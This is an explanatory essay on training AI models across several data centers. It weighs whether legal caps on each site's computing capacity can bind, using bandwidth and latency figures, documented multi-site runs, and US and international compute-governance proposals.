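# Training AI across several data centers, and whether caps on each site's computing power can hold

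## How a model is trained on many chips, and what it means for a site cap to bind

Developers train the largest AI models on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips at once. Historically, they put all the chips for one training run in a single data center, because the chips exchange results constantly and short connections carry data fastest. Some developers now train one model across several data centers connected by long-distance optical fiber. This matters for a proposal in AI governance called a *site cap*, a legal limit on the computing capacity that one site may hold. A site here means one data center campus, whose buildings share a location and a local network. A site cap would do little to constrain a developer that could build ten sites under the limit and run them as one machine.

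There are three views on the proposal. The first is that distance hampers a developer so much that a site cap works on its own. The second is that a site cap needs a matching *link cap*, a legal limit on the data rate between AI sites. The third is that both kinds of cap matter less than counting chips and total computation. All three views depend on how much data chips must exchange during training, and how often.

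### A training step

The chips are *accelerators* built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. A model is a very large set of numbers, called *parameters*, which training adjusts little by little. Text enters the model as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.

*The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) divides a training step into four phases. In the forward pass, the model processes some text and predicts the next token at every position. In the backward pass, the chips work back from the prediction errors to find how much each parameter contributed to them. The result is the *gradient*, a set of corrections with one entry per parameter. A chip's memory limits how much text it can process at once, so the chips usually go through several small batches and add up the gradients. After that, they change the parameters and the next step begins. A typical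 run of this kind uses one million to ten million tokens per step.

The gradient has one entry per parameter, so it is about as large as the model. At 2 bytes per entry, the gradient of a model with one trillion parameters is 2 terabytes.

A single chip is too slow and has too little memory to train a large model. Avesani and colleagues measured one Nvidia L40S accelerator at about 105,000 tokens a second while training a copy of GPT-2, an early language model with some 128 million parameters. They roughly estimated that the same chip would need more than three years to train a model ten times larger on a trillion tokens of text. Memory is an even tighter limit. The parameters of a 100-billion-parameter model fill about 200 gigabytes, and training often takes four to ten times that much memory to hold gradients and other working data as well. Current accelerators hold tens of gigabytes, or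 hundreds at most. Meta therefore trained Llama 3.1 405B on around 16,000 GPUs for about two months, which Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* cites to show how far clusters have grown.

### Three ways to split the work

The simplest way to use many chips is *data parallelism*. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes different text. The groups then average their gradients and apply the same correction, which keeps the copies identical. Doing this after every step is called *synchronous data-parallel training*. Each step requires one exchange, the size of the whole gradient. Avesani and colleagues put this exchange at 256 megabytes per update for eight chips training the GPT-2-sized model. A common way to do the averaging is to arrange the participants in a ring and pass pieces of the gradient around it. Each participant then sends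 a little under twice the gradient's size, whether eight take part or eight hundred.

*Pipeline parallelism* splits the model instead of the text. A language model is a stack of layers, and each group of chips holds a few successive ones. Each group runs its layers, sends the intermediate results (the *activations*) to the next group, and later receives the corresponding gradients back from it. In the GPT-2-sized example, about 50 megabytes cross each boundary between groups in each direction for every small batch. With today's larger models, a single transfer often exceeds 32 megabytes, according to *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025). Traffic stays modest because only neighboring groups exchange data. But a group cannot start until its input arrives, so its chips can sit idle. Engineers reduce the idle time by feeding the batch through in small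 pieces, which changes the timing of the transfers but not their total volume.

*Tensor parallelism* divides the arithmetic within each layer. The chips that share a layer must combine their partial results twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. In an eight-chip example from Avesani and colleagues, each exchange is again about 50 megabytes, and the chips must make one every 1.5 milliseconds in the forward pass and every 3 milliseconds in the backward pass. Engineers therefore normally use tensor parallelism only among chips in the same server.

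Large runs combine all of these. Epoch AI gives the example of Falcon-180B, which trained on 4,096 GPUs. They held 64 copies of the model, each split into 8 pipeline stages, with 8 chips sharing the arithmetic of each stage. This arrangement suggests that a developer with several sites would keep tensor parallelism inside each server and the pipeline inside each site. Every site would then hold at least one complete copy of the model, and only gradients would travel between sites. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, likewise describe data parallelism as the way to train across distant data centers. A developer could also run the pipeline from one site to the next, but this would add the long-distance delay to every pass through the model.

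### Networks inside a site and fiber between sites

A connection's *bandwidth* is the amount of data it carries per second, in bits (8 bits make a byte), and its *latency* is the time a signal takes to cross it. The time needed to send a 2-terabyte gradient depends mainly on bandwidth. Latency also matters for the small, very frequent exchanges of tensor parallelism, because each exchange has to finish before the arithmetic can continue, even if bandwidth is high.

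Inside a server, the sixth version of PCI Express, the general-purpose connection between components, carries up to about 128 gigabytes (roughly 1,000 gigabits) a second. Nvidia's dedicated connections between GPUs are faster. Between servers at the same site, each link carries hundreds of gigabits a second, and a large site has many links working in parallel. Between sites, all the traffic shares the fiber that the developer owns or leases.

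A developer can expand that fiber to get more bandwidth, within limits. The United States has a great deal of *dark fiber*, installed cable that carries no signal until someone attaches equipment at its ends. Kryś and colleagues cite analysis suggesting that the largest cloud companies could use it to synchronize training over long distances. Latency can't be reduced much, because light takes about 5 microseconds to travel each kilometer of glass fiber. Over 500 km, the delay is 2.5 milliseconds each way, nearly 300 times the 9 microseconds that Epoch AI assumes for an exchange between chips in one cluster.

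The delay between sites rules out tensor parallelism. In the GPT-2-sized example, the next exchange would be due before the signal from the last one had arrived. Synchronous data parallelism, with one exchange per step, can tolerate far more delay but needs far more bandwidth. *Low-communication training* methods let the sites work separately for many steps and exchange smaller or less frequent updates.

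### Why regulate the site

Kryś and colleagues call large centralized clusters an attractive lever for governance because they are "easily detectable and concentrated in the hands of a few entities". Both claims hold up fairly well for the biggest sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably detect data centers larger than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents. (An *H100-equivalent* is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 accelerator, about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second.) A site with 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts by the estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), thirteen times the detection threshold. Analysts at the research group Epoch AI identify such sites by their cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substations, as the group's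 *Methodology* explains. The notes to a draft treaty that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* assume that intelligence agencies already know where the large data centers are.

Ownership is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count of chip ownership, so a regulator would need to contact only a few companies to reach most of it.

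Another advantage of a site cap is that the regulator doesn't need to know who is using the site or for what. Who rents a data center is often secret, and what its chips are computing is even harder to establish from outside. The regulator does need to know the site's capacity, which outsiders can measure only roughly. Epoch AI estimates that about 80% of its power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. With that accuracy, an outside analyst could tell a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents from one of 300,000, but might well miss one that had grown to 130,000. Enforcing the cap closely would therefore require declarations and inspections.

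A site cap would also need a sharper definition of a site than researchers have needed so far. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) count a system as one if it stands on "a contiguous campus". Epoch AI, whose database covers 99 large AI data centers, uses a rule of thumb that the buildings should be less than 10 km apart. If a law used that rule, two campuses 15 km apart would count as two sites, each with its own allowance, even though a 15 km cable between them would add very little delay. The essay *Keep the Future Human* instead proposes that each chip carry a hardware-enforced list of the other chips it may connect to, which would cap the size of a communicating cluster wherever the chips were.

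### When a cap binds

A site cap *binds* if it reduces the training a developer can complete in a given time. Whether it does so depends on three quantities:

usable capacity = number of sites × cap × training efficiency

*Training efficiency* is the useful training achieved across the sites, as a share of what the same chips would achieve at one site. It falls if chips sit idle waiting for data from other sites. It also falls if the model learns less from each operation, which can happen when sites synchronize less often.

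Suppose a developer owns a million H100-equivalents and wants to put them all on one campus. A cap of 100,000 per site means it must build ten sites instead. At 95% efficiency, it keeps the equivalent of 950,000, so it loses 5% of its training capacity and has to spend money on extra buildings and fiber. Halving the cap to 50,000 would require twenty sites but, if efficiency held, would leave the same 950,000. As long as efficiency stays high and the developer can build as many sites as it likes, the cap limits the size of each site but barely reduces total training capacity, however low it is set.

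Both conditions can fail. Efficiency is unlikely to be the same for two sites as for twenty, and it depends on the distance, the fiber and the training method. Shortages of money, power or permits may limit the number of sites, although they would also restrain a developer with no cap. A law could also limit the number of sites per developer, but that would in effect limit the developer's total capacity to the number of sites times the cap.

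Suppose the cap is 100,000 H100-equivalents per site, and a developer has ten sites at that limit, 500 km apart. It wants to train a dense model (one in which every token passes through all the parameters) with one trillion parameters, using 10²⁷ operations in total. Its chips run at 40% utilization, which means they achieve 40% of their theoretical peak when training within a site. Training efficiency is a separate discount that covers only the loss from spreading the run over several sites.

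The example is not large by the standards of late 2026. The largest site in the world had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and the maximum has since doubled about every seven months, by Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, now has slightly more computing power than all ten of the example's sites together. The five largest sites each have more than seven times the computing power the example's cap allows, so a real law with that cap would have to specify what their owners should do with the excess.

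One capped site performs 100,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 operations a second, or about 4 × 10¹⁹, so 10²⁷ operations would take it about 290 days. Epoch AI observes that training runs rarely exceed six months, because the hardware and software go out of date. In six months a single site would perform only about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, so the cap binds for a developer confined to one site. With ten sites, whether it binds depends on efficiency.

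| Training efficiency across ten sites | Usable capacity (H100-equivalents) | Days to finish the run |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000,000 | about 29 |
| 80% | 800,000 | about 37 |
| 50% | 500,000 | about 59 |
| 25% | 250,000 | about 117 |
| 10% | 100,000 | about 290 |

Ten sites finish the run sooner than one unless their efficiency falls to 10% or lower. Even at 50%, which an engineer would consider very poor, the run finishes in two months. The developer can meet a six-month deadline with just two sites if they work together at 81% efficiency or better.

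The figures are approximate, mostly in ways that make the cap look more effective. They assume 16-bit arithmetic, while Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast. With 8-bit numbers and the same utilization, one capped site would need about 145 days, so even a developer with a single site would finish within six months. The figures also assume a large amount of training text. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the run covers about 170 trillion tokens, roughly eight times as many as it would at 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Epoch AI takes as the most efficient use of computation. A developer who stopped nearer that ratio would finish much sooner, whether it used one site or ten.

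## Training runs that already span several sites

The ten-site example assumed that a developer can train one model across sites 500 km apart. The best evidence for this is a developer's own statement that it trained a named model at several sites. More often, a company describes a network it has built for such training, which shows that it expected the network to be worth the money, but not that it has trained anything that way. Vendors also announce links they hope to sell, usually with exact figures for speed and delay but little about training.

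Companies use the words "data center", "cluster" and "region" loosely, so "several data centers" can mean neighboring buildings on one campus, which would count as a single site under a per-site cap.

### Runs that developers have confirmed

The earliest case is Gemini Ultra, the largest of Google's first Gemini models. Google's Gemini Team (2023) reported in *Gemini* that it trained the model on TPUv4 accelerators in several data centers. The previous flagship, PaLM 2, had needed only one facility. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, said in an interview for DCD's *Training Gemini* that the run used "multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites", but declined to say how many. He distinguished sites from clusters, so he probably did not mean buildings on one campus.

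Google split the work much as a developer under a site cap would. It grouped the chips into "superpods" of 4,096, kept each copy of the model inside a superpod, and used synchronous data-parallel training between superpods, including across data centers. The run was small by current standards. A superpod has the computing power of about 1,100 H100s, so Google would have needed nearly 90 superpods to reach the example's cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents.

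Google has not published the distances between the sites where it trained Gemini Ultra. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) identified two groups of campuses that Google could use together. One has three campuses about 15 miles (24 km) apart around Council Bluffs, Iowa, and Omaha, Nebraska, and a fourth about 50 miles (80 km) away in Lincoln. The other has three campuses around Columbus, Ohio. The analysts expected each group to reach about a gigawatt by 2026. Over 80 km the delay is 0.4 milliseconds each way, compared with 2.5 milliseconds in the 500 km example. Google may well have trained Gemini Ultra over distances like these.

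OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters to train GPT-4.5, which it released in February 2025. It gave no locations, distances or link speeds. OpenAI's paper *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* mentions synchronous jobs that fill several data centers on the same power grid. A grid can cover several states, so this barely narrows down the distance between the sites.

Those statements are now old, and the fullest account of a 2026 run concerns a cluster in one place. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained its Muse models on the first phase of Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio. Prometheus has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings, connected by miles of fiber, and Meta plans to expand it to about a million. During pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text, the cluster achieved more than 85% "goodput",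 a measure of how much of its time went into useful work. It was interrupted about once every 47,000 GPU-hours, which would mean once every 28 minutes for a job on 100,000 GPUs.

If a cap applied to whole campuses, Prometheus would be one site far over the limit. If it applied to single buildings, Prometheus would already be a multi-site cluster, and Muse would show that such clusters can train frontier models. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a design in which the network inside a building can typically carry about 4.5 times as much data as the connections from it to the other buildings.

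### Networks built for training across sites

Microsoft has gone furthest in joining distant sites. Its two Fairwater campuses, in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and near Atlanta, Georgia, are about 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. A signal takes at least 5.6 milliseconds to travel that far through fiber. Microsoft calls the network between the campuses its AI WAN (wide area network). Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* gives the network's length as 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber, some of it new and some bought years earlier. The company promised that sites in different states would train a model together in weeks instead of months.

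When Microsoft announced the pair in November 2025, only Atlanta was fully running. The first Wisconsin building began operating in April 2026, with an estimated capacity of 446,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced in June that the building was finished (WisBusiness, *Microsoft brings online 'world's most powerful supercomputer' in Mount Pleasant*, 2026). A training run using all of both buildings therefore could not have begun before spring 2026.

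The only published capacity for the AI WAN dates from May 2025, when Scott Guthrie, who heads Microsoft's cloud business, put it at up to 400 terabits a second. He did not say whether this was for one pair of sites or the whole network, and Microsoft does not appear to have updated the figure. Microsoft's *Unlocking the future* gives a larger number, more than 4,000 terabits a second, but that covers Azure's entire wide area network, including ordinary customer traffic.

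SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* estimates that each Fairwater building holds more than 150,000 GPUs. Even if all 400 terabits a second served one pair of buildings, the link would provide less than 2.7 gigabits a second per GPU. Inside a site, each GPU gets 800 gigabits a second, according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025). But data parallelism needs much less than the full internal speed. At 400 terabits a second, the 2-terabyte gradient of a trillion-parameter model would cross the link in 0.04 seconds.

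Microsoft has not named a model that it or OpenAI trained across both sites. Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, said in the November 2025 announcement that developers would need to train across regions, but that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". In March 2026, Microsoft engineer Yawei Yin was still describing "blockers" to networks of this kind, in a talk covered by Converge Digest. He listed fiber damage from bullets, rodents, excavators and landslides, and warned that synchronous training tolerates such breaks poorly.

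Microsoft also describes a less demanding use of the AI WAN, which is to assign different kinds of work, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, to whichever site has room. Each job could then stay at one site. Data Center Frontier says pre-training typically does, but it cites no source and acknowledges using AI to help write the article. Microsoft's MAI-Base-1 is a firmer example. According to the reference page *MAI-1*, the company trained this trillion-parameter model on 8,192 GPUs in a single network. Each GPU is equivalent to roughly 2.5 H100s, so the run used about 20,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of what the example's cap would allow at one site.

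Google's most specific recent claim came in April 2026, when Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026) wrote in *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* that the company can connect 134,000 of its newest training chips in one data center, or more than a million across several sites, into one training cluster. For Nvidia's GPUs, they gave limits of 80,000 in one data center and 960,000 across sites. A month later, Koley and Singh (2026), in *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks*, claimed "near-linear scaling" up to a million chips, meaning that doubling the chips nearly doubles the speed. If that held across distant sites, a cap on each site would reduce Google's training capacity very little. But Koley and Singh did not say how far apart the chips were or what was being trained on them, and neither post names a model that Google trained across several sites.

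Meta's published examples of link capacity between a pair of data center regions range from 16 to 48 petabits a second, or 40 to 120 times Microsoft's 400 terabits a second. According to Meta's *10x Backbone* (2025), one pair of fibers carries 51.2 terabits a second, so a link of that size would need between about 310 and 940 pairs. Few existing routes have that much fiber to spare, and Meta usually has to lay more. The company described one link between two sites as twice the size of the global backbone it had built over the previous ten years.

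Meta also keeps these links short, because delay slows a cluster down. Its planners look for new locations near an existing one and move outward only until they have found enough capacity. The first links need no amplifier stations, which routes longer than about 150 km require. Meta intends to connect regions hundreds of kilometers apart, according to Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics*. The company has not named a model trained over such a link.

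Less evidence is available about other developers. Patel and colleagues reported in 2024 that Anthropic, like Google and OpenAI, was already carrying out plans to train at several campuses. Anthropic does not appear to have confirmed such a run, and neither do Amazon, xAI or the leading Chinese developers. The lack of confirmation is weak evidence that they haven't done one. Patel and colleagues also wrote that companies had almost stopped publishing how they keep large runs going when hardware fails, because the methods had become so valuable.

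### A link that customers can buy

WhiteFiber, a much smaller company that rents out computing power, has published details that large developers leave out. In October 2026 it began selling access to GPUs that customers can use as one cluster, though they sit in two data centers 83 km apart. Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*, reports a bandwidth of 136 terabits a second and a guaranteed round trip of 0.9 milliseconds. An earlier test over the same distance reached 111.2 terabits a second. These are the company's own figures, though the delay is easy to check. Light takes about 0.83 milliseconds to travel 83 km of fiber and back, which leaves less than 0.1 milliseconds for the equipment.

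The link runs over 12 strands of dark fiber leased from the network operator Zayo. If the strands work in pairs, one for each direction, each pair carries about 23 terabits a second, less than half of what Meta gets from a pair. With Meta's equipment, the same 12 strands could carry about 307 terabits a second, comparable to the 400 terabits that Microsoft announced in 2025. A company of modest size can therefore lease enough fiber for a link of roughly that capacity.

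*Inside WhiteFiber's long-distance scale-across deployment* (Haim, 2026) calls this the first commercial deployment of its kind. Haim works for DriveNets, which supplied the network equipment. Lagonsin doesn't give the number of GPUs or name any customer or model that has used the link, so Lagonsin's account is evidence about bandwidth and delay but not about training.

| Case | Sites and distance | Link capacity | Date | Model trained |
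|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini Ultra | Several sites, distance undisclosed | Undisclosed | 2023 | Gemini Ultra |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.5 | Several clusters, distance undisclosed | Undisclosed | 2025 | GPT-4.5 |
| Meta, Prometheus | Several buildings in New Albany, Ohio | Undisclosed for the Muse runs | 2026 | Muse |
| Meta, links between regions | First links under about 150 km | 16–48 petabits a second per pair of regions | 2025–2026 | None named |
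| Microsoft, Fairwater | Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 1,100 km | Up to 400 terabits a second (2025 figure) | Both running since April 2026 | None named |
| Google, million-chip cluster | Several sites, distance undisclosed | Undisclosed | 2026 | None named |
| WhiteFiber | Two data centers, 83 km | 136 terabits a second | October 2026 | None named |

No row in the table gives both a model's name and the distance between its sites. Gemini Ultra shows that synchronous training across sites has been practical since 2023, though perhaps only within one metropolitan area. Fairwater shows that Microsoft thinks linking sites 1,100 km apart is worth paying for. Nobody has confirmed that a commercial model was trained synchronously over a distance like the example's 500 km. Google and OpenAI have not said how much efficiency their multi-site runs lost, so Nvidia's and Meta's measured tests are better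 evidence of the efficiency loss. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo and a run by the developer Core Automation used low-communication training instead of synchronous training.

### Why developers split training without a cap

Companies split training across sites mainly because of electricity. In the talk that Converge Digest covered, Yin, the Microsoft engineer, put a conventional cloud data center at 50 to 300 megawatts and the AI clusters now being planned at 1,000 to 5,000. Few places can supply that much to one customer, and approval for new power can take years. Koley and Singh point out that moving data over fiber is far easier than moving electricity. Google therefore builds where it can get power and connects the campuses afterward.

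Land and permits matter too. Meta found that the clusters it wanted no longer fit on its existing campuses, even counting undeveloped land next door. Microsoft says it built the second Fairwater so far from the first because of the availability of land and power. WhiteFiber offers its link as a way around slow permits for large new campuses. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers*, also cites cooling and names Google, Cisco and Marvell among the companies working on networks between regions.

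These limits apply only to the largest runs. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Fairwater Atlanta alone could repeat GPT-4's training run 23 times a month. A developer needs a second site only when a run is too big for the largest site it can get, or when it wants the result sooner than that site could produce it.

Developers already split training runs across sites because of limits on power. A site cap would give them another reason to do so, and it would ease the power problem. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first Wisconsin building uses 369 megawatts for 446,000 H100-equivalents. At that ratio, a site at the example's cap would need about 83 megawatts for its computing equipment, no more than an ordinary cloud data center. Ten connections of that size are probably easier to get than one of 830 megawatts. A developer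 might not have to build all ten sites. According to Lagonsin, WhiteFiber argues that existing city and telecom facilities with spare power could join a shared cluster.

Still, developers who are free to choose build very large sites first and link them second. Epoch AI projects that the Wisconsin campus will grow tenfold by mid-2028, to about 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Microsoft even stacked the GPUs on two floors to shorten the cables between them. Developers may prefer large sites partly because one big campus is cheaper to build and run than ten small ones, but the effort to shorten cables suggests that distance is also a disadvantage. Under the example's cap, a company with Wisconsin's present capacity would need five sites, and by 2028, with the projected growth, it would need 46. Fairwater joins only two sites, both very large, and no developer has publicly described an arrangement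 like the one a cap would require.

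## The case that a site cap works without a cap on links

Microsoft's Fairwater network joins two very large sites. A site cap would make a developer join many medium-sized ones instead, and supporters of a site cap without a link cap argue that this is harder. Their case holds even if training across capped sites is possible, as long as the extra cost and delay are large and governments can enforce a site cap sooner and more reliably than a more complicated rule.

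### Large sites are easy to find and count

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the organization's scientific advisers, points out that inspectors can measure computing capacity and that only a few companies have much of it. Splitting a training run over capped sites would not hide it, because each site in the ten-site example would still be far above 10 megawatts, the size above which satellites reliably find data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the source of that threshold, an image classifier that found every data center above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed the smaller ones. They can't rule out a deliberately hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

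However, public information shows who owns AI chips better than it shows where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the facilities for only about 15%. Epoch AI looked only for the largest facilities, so a government could find many more. Still, these figures support counting each company's chips at least as well as they support capping sites.

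### Splitting a run costs money and time

A developer with ten sites needs ten substations, ten sets of backup generators, ten repair crews, and fiber to connect the sites. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis as saying that Microsoft alone had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies to connect its data centers. A million H100-equivalents would cost roughly $20 billion, at about $50,000 per Nvidia B200 GPU and counting each B200 as 2.5 H100s, so a $10 billion fiber bill would add about 50% to the cost of the chips. But Microsoft's deals cover a whole network, and no cap forced Microsoft to sign them.

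More sites and links also mean more failures. If a fault disconnects each of ten sites 1% of the time, independently of the others, all ten will be working together only about 90% of the time. A run that had to stop whenever one site dropped out would therefore lose about a tenth of its time. But each site holds a complete copy of the model, so a well-designed run could continue on the other nine, and its average loss would be closer to 1%. Writing and testing the software for this takes skilled engineers, but a developer can reuse it, so most of the work is for the first run.

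The capacity of the world's largest site has doubled about every seven months. If a developer's total capacity grew at the same rate, a site cap that cut training efficiency to 50% would set it back by one doubling, or about seven months. At 80% efficiency, the setback would be a little over two months. If joining sites didn't work at all, the developer would be stuck at 100,000 H100-equivalents and fall further behind every month.

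Construction might add little to the delay. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a $3 billion data center takes one to two years to build, and a very large one costing $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three. A developer that could build ten smaller sites at once might therefore finish them sooner than one giant campus. It could do that without a cap too, so the cap wouldn't speed it up, but having to build ten sites wouldn't necessarily slow it down.

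Supporters of computing limits argue that even a temporary delay is worth having. In "How to not build AGI", a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre argues that limits would give society "valuable time" to decide what to build, though he expects the limits to weaken. He cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. If language models improved at that rate, the example's run, which takes a single capped site 290 days, would take the same site 116 days a year later. A government would have to keep lowering the cap to preserve its effect, even if no developer joined two sites.

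### A simple rule

Aguirre wants prohibitions to set hard limits that are as unambiguous as possible. A site cap fits that description fairly well, because an inspector can visit a known place, count the chips and check the power supply. To enforce a link cap, the inspector would also have to establish how much data every cable leaving the site could carry, and a company can increase that amount by changing the equipment at the two ends.

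Governments could also agree on a simple rule sooner. Aguirre notes that the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to taking effect. If the largest site's computing power kept doubling every seven months, it would grow about 60-fold in that time. A crude rule that governments adopted in one year might therefore restrain developers more than a better one that took four, provided developers could not easily get around the crude rule.

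### The US reporting rule

The United States once defined a large computing cluster partly by its location. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed such a cluster to report its existence, location and computing power. It set no upper limit. The text in the Federal Register (2023) gives three conditions, which were to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own:

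- The machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter".
- A network of more than 100 gigabits a second connected them "transitively", so two machines counted as connected if a chain of fast links ran between them through other machines.
- Their theoretical maximum capacity was 10²⁰ operations a second for training AI, or about 101,000 H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision.

Each site in the ten-site example has a capacity of 9.89 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, just under the threshold. A developer could have owned all ten, joined them with any amount of fiber and reported none of them as a large cluster. It would still have had to report the model, because the order separately covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, wherever the chips were.

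The order did leave one gap for split runs. It directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule that would make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained powerful models. By default, a model fell under that rule only if it needed more than 10²⁶ operations and trained on a cluster that met the three conditions, including being in a single data center. A foreign customer could have stayed outside the rule by splitting a run between two data centers of 60,000 H100s each.

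In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed its own reporting rule with a different definition (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal dropped the single-data-center condition, raised the network speed to more than 300 gigabits a second and kept the capacity threshold at 10²⁰. Companies would have had to report every quarter, including on clusters they planned to acquire in the next six months. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds for models and clusters. The proposal still referred to "data center networking" but did not define it, so it is unclear whether fiber between distant sites would have counted. If it had, the example's ten sites would have formed one reportable cluster.

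President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code. A later order (Federal Register, 2025) told officials to review all actions taken under the revoked order.

### Proposals for international limits

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them give numerical thresholds: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's essay. The thresholds for computing speed look most like site caps.

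| Proposal | Total training computation banned above | Computing speed banned above | Computing speed licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ operations | No figure | No figure |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ operations | No figure | 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ operations | 10¹⁹ a second (about 10,000 H100-equivalents) | 10¹⁷ a second (about 100) |
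| Aguirre | 10²⁷ operations | 10²⁰ a second (about 100,000) | 10¹⁸ a second (about 1,000) |

Aguirre's upper limit matches the capacity in the US order almost exactly, but it applies to the rate of computation behind a model's outputs rather than to a site. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define this rate as the computation used to produce the next output, divided by the time between outputs. For one model answering questions at a steady rate, that is roughly the speed of the cluster running it. A company could own any number of sites above the limit as long as no single model exceeded it. Training has a separate limit of 10²⁷ operations in total, however many sites take part.

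Aguirre's plan would also require hardware in a "high-speed-interconnected cluster" capable of 10¹⁸ operations a second to get regular permission from a remote supervisor to keep computing. He does not specify how fast "high-speed" is, or discuss training across several sites. In a footnote, he explains that he wants to cap the size of connected clusters because training large models needs very high bandwidth between chips, "at least currently". A site cap without a cap on links depends on the same assumption.

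Miotti's plan is probably closer to a site cap. Koopmanschap and Barten list its 10¹⁹ limit as a processing speed, without specifying whether it applies to a site, a connected cluster or an owner. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from the group behind the plan, would require "cloud service providers and data centres" to have a license above a lower figure, 10¹⁷. If the 10¹⁹ ban also applied to data centers, it would be a site cap a tenth the size of the example's, and one site at that limit would need about eight years for the example's run. The brief does not mention training across sites, so it is unclear whether two data centers joined by fiber would count as one.

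The phrase "compute cap" can also refer to a limit on AI systems themselves. *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap*, a draft that Miotti co-wrote, would ban the development of AI systems above a threshold of computation, and does not use site size as its main limit.

All four proposals combine a site cap with a limit on total training computation. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include restrictions on bandwidth or latency in the hardware. Miotti's does not, which is another reason to regard it as the closest published example of a site cap without a link cap. Scher and colleagues, by contrast, define a cluster by its network connections as well as its location.

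### The skeptical view of decentralized training

The *Transformer* article gives the best-known technical argument that distance will hold developers back. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, explained that every connection adds a fixed delay because equipment has to load and unload the data. Longer routes usually pass through more connections, and light in fiber travels at two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Cables also have limited bandwidth, and the large updates they must carry grow as models do. Erdil concluded that training a frontier model over the ordinary internet was almost impossible. The article treats training across several smaller data centers as feasible but less efficient.

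The argument about bandwidth has held up worst. The links that Microsoft and Meta have described could carry a trillion-parameter model's gradient in a fraction of a second. Equipment can also add little delay, as WhiteFiber's link shows. Erdil was right that delay grows with distance, but synchronous data-parallel training can tolerate a good deal of delay.

The article's example of a model trained with DiLoCo, a low-communication method, had 10 billion parameters. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo and Core Automation's run are newer evidence. OpenAI has also confirmed that it used several clusters for GPT-4.5, whereas *Transformer* reported only hints that OpenAI could train across data centers.

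Other parts of the article are better supported. It inferred from companies' preference for giant data centers that splitting a run must make training substantially less efficient. Companies still have that preference, as Microsoft's plans for Wisconsin show, although lower costs may explain part of it.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told *Transformer* that only about a dozen companies could assemble enough capacity for a frontier model, even across several locations. That is still plausible because ownership is so concentrated. But the article's measures are tracking these companies' chip purchases and having cloud providers share information about large customers, and a government could do both without capping any site. The article also argues that the fiber between sites would require construction projects that are easy to spot, but WhiteFiber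 leased fiber that was already in the ground.

*Transformer* itself warned that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, needs fewer updates between chips and might be easier to spread across sites. Erdil said at the time that researchers did not understand reinforcement learning well enough to be sure.

### What would have to be true

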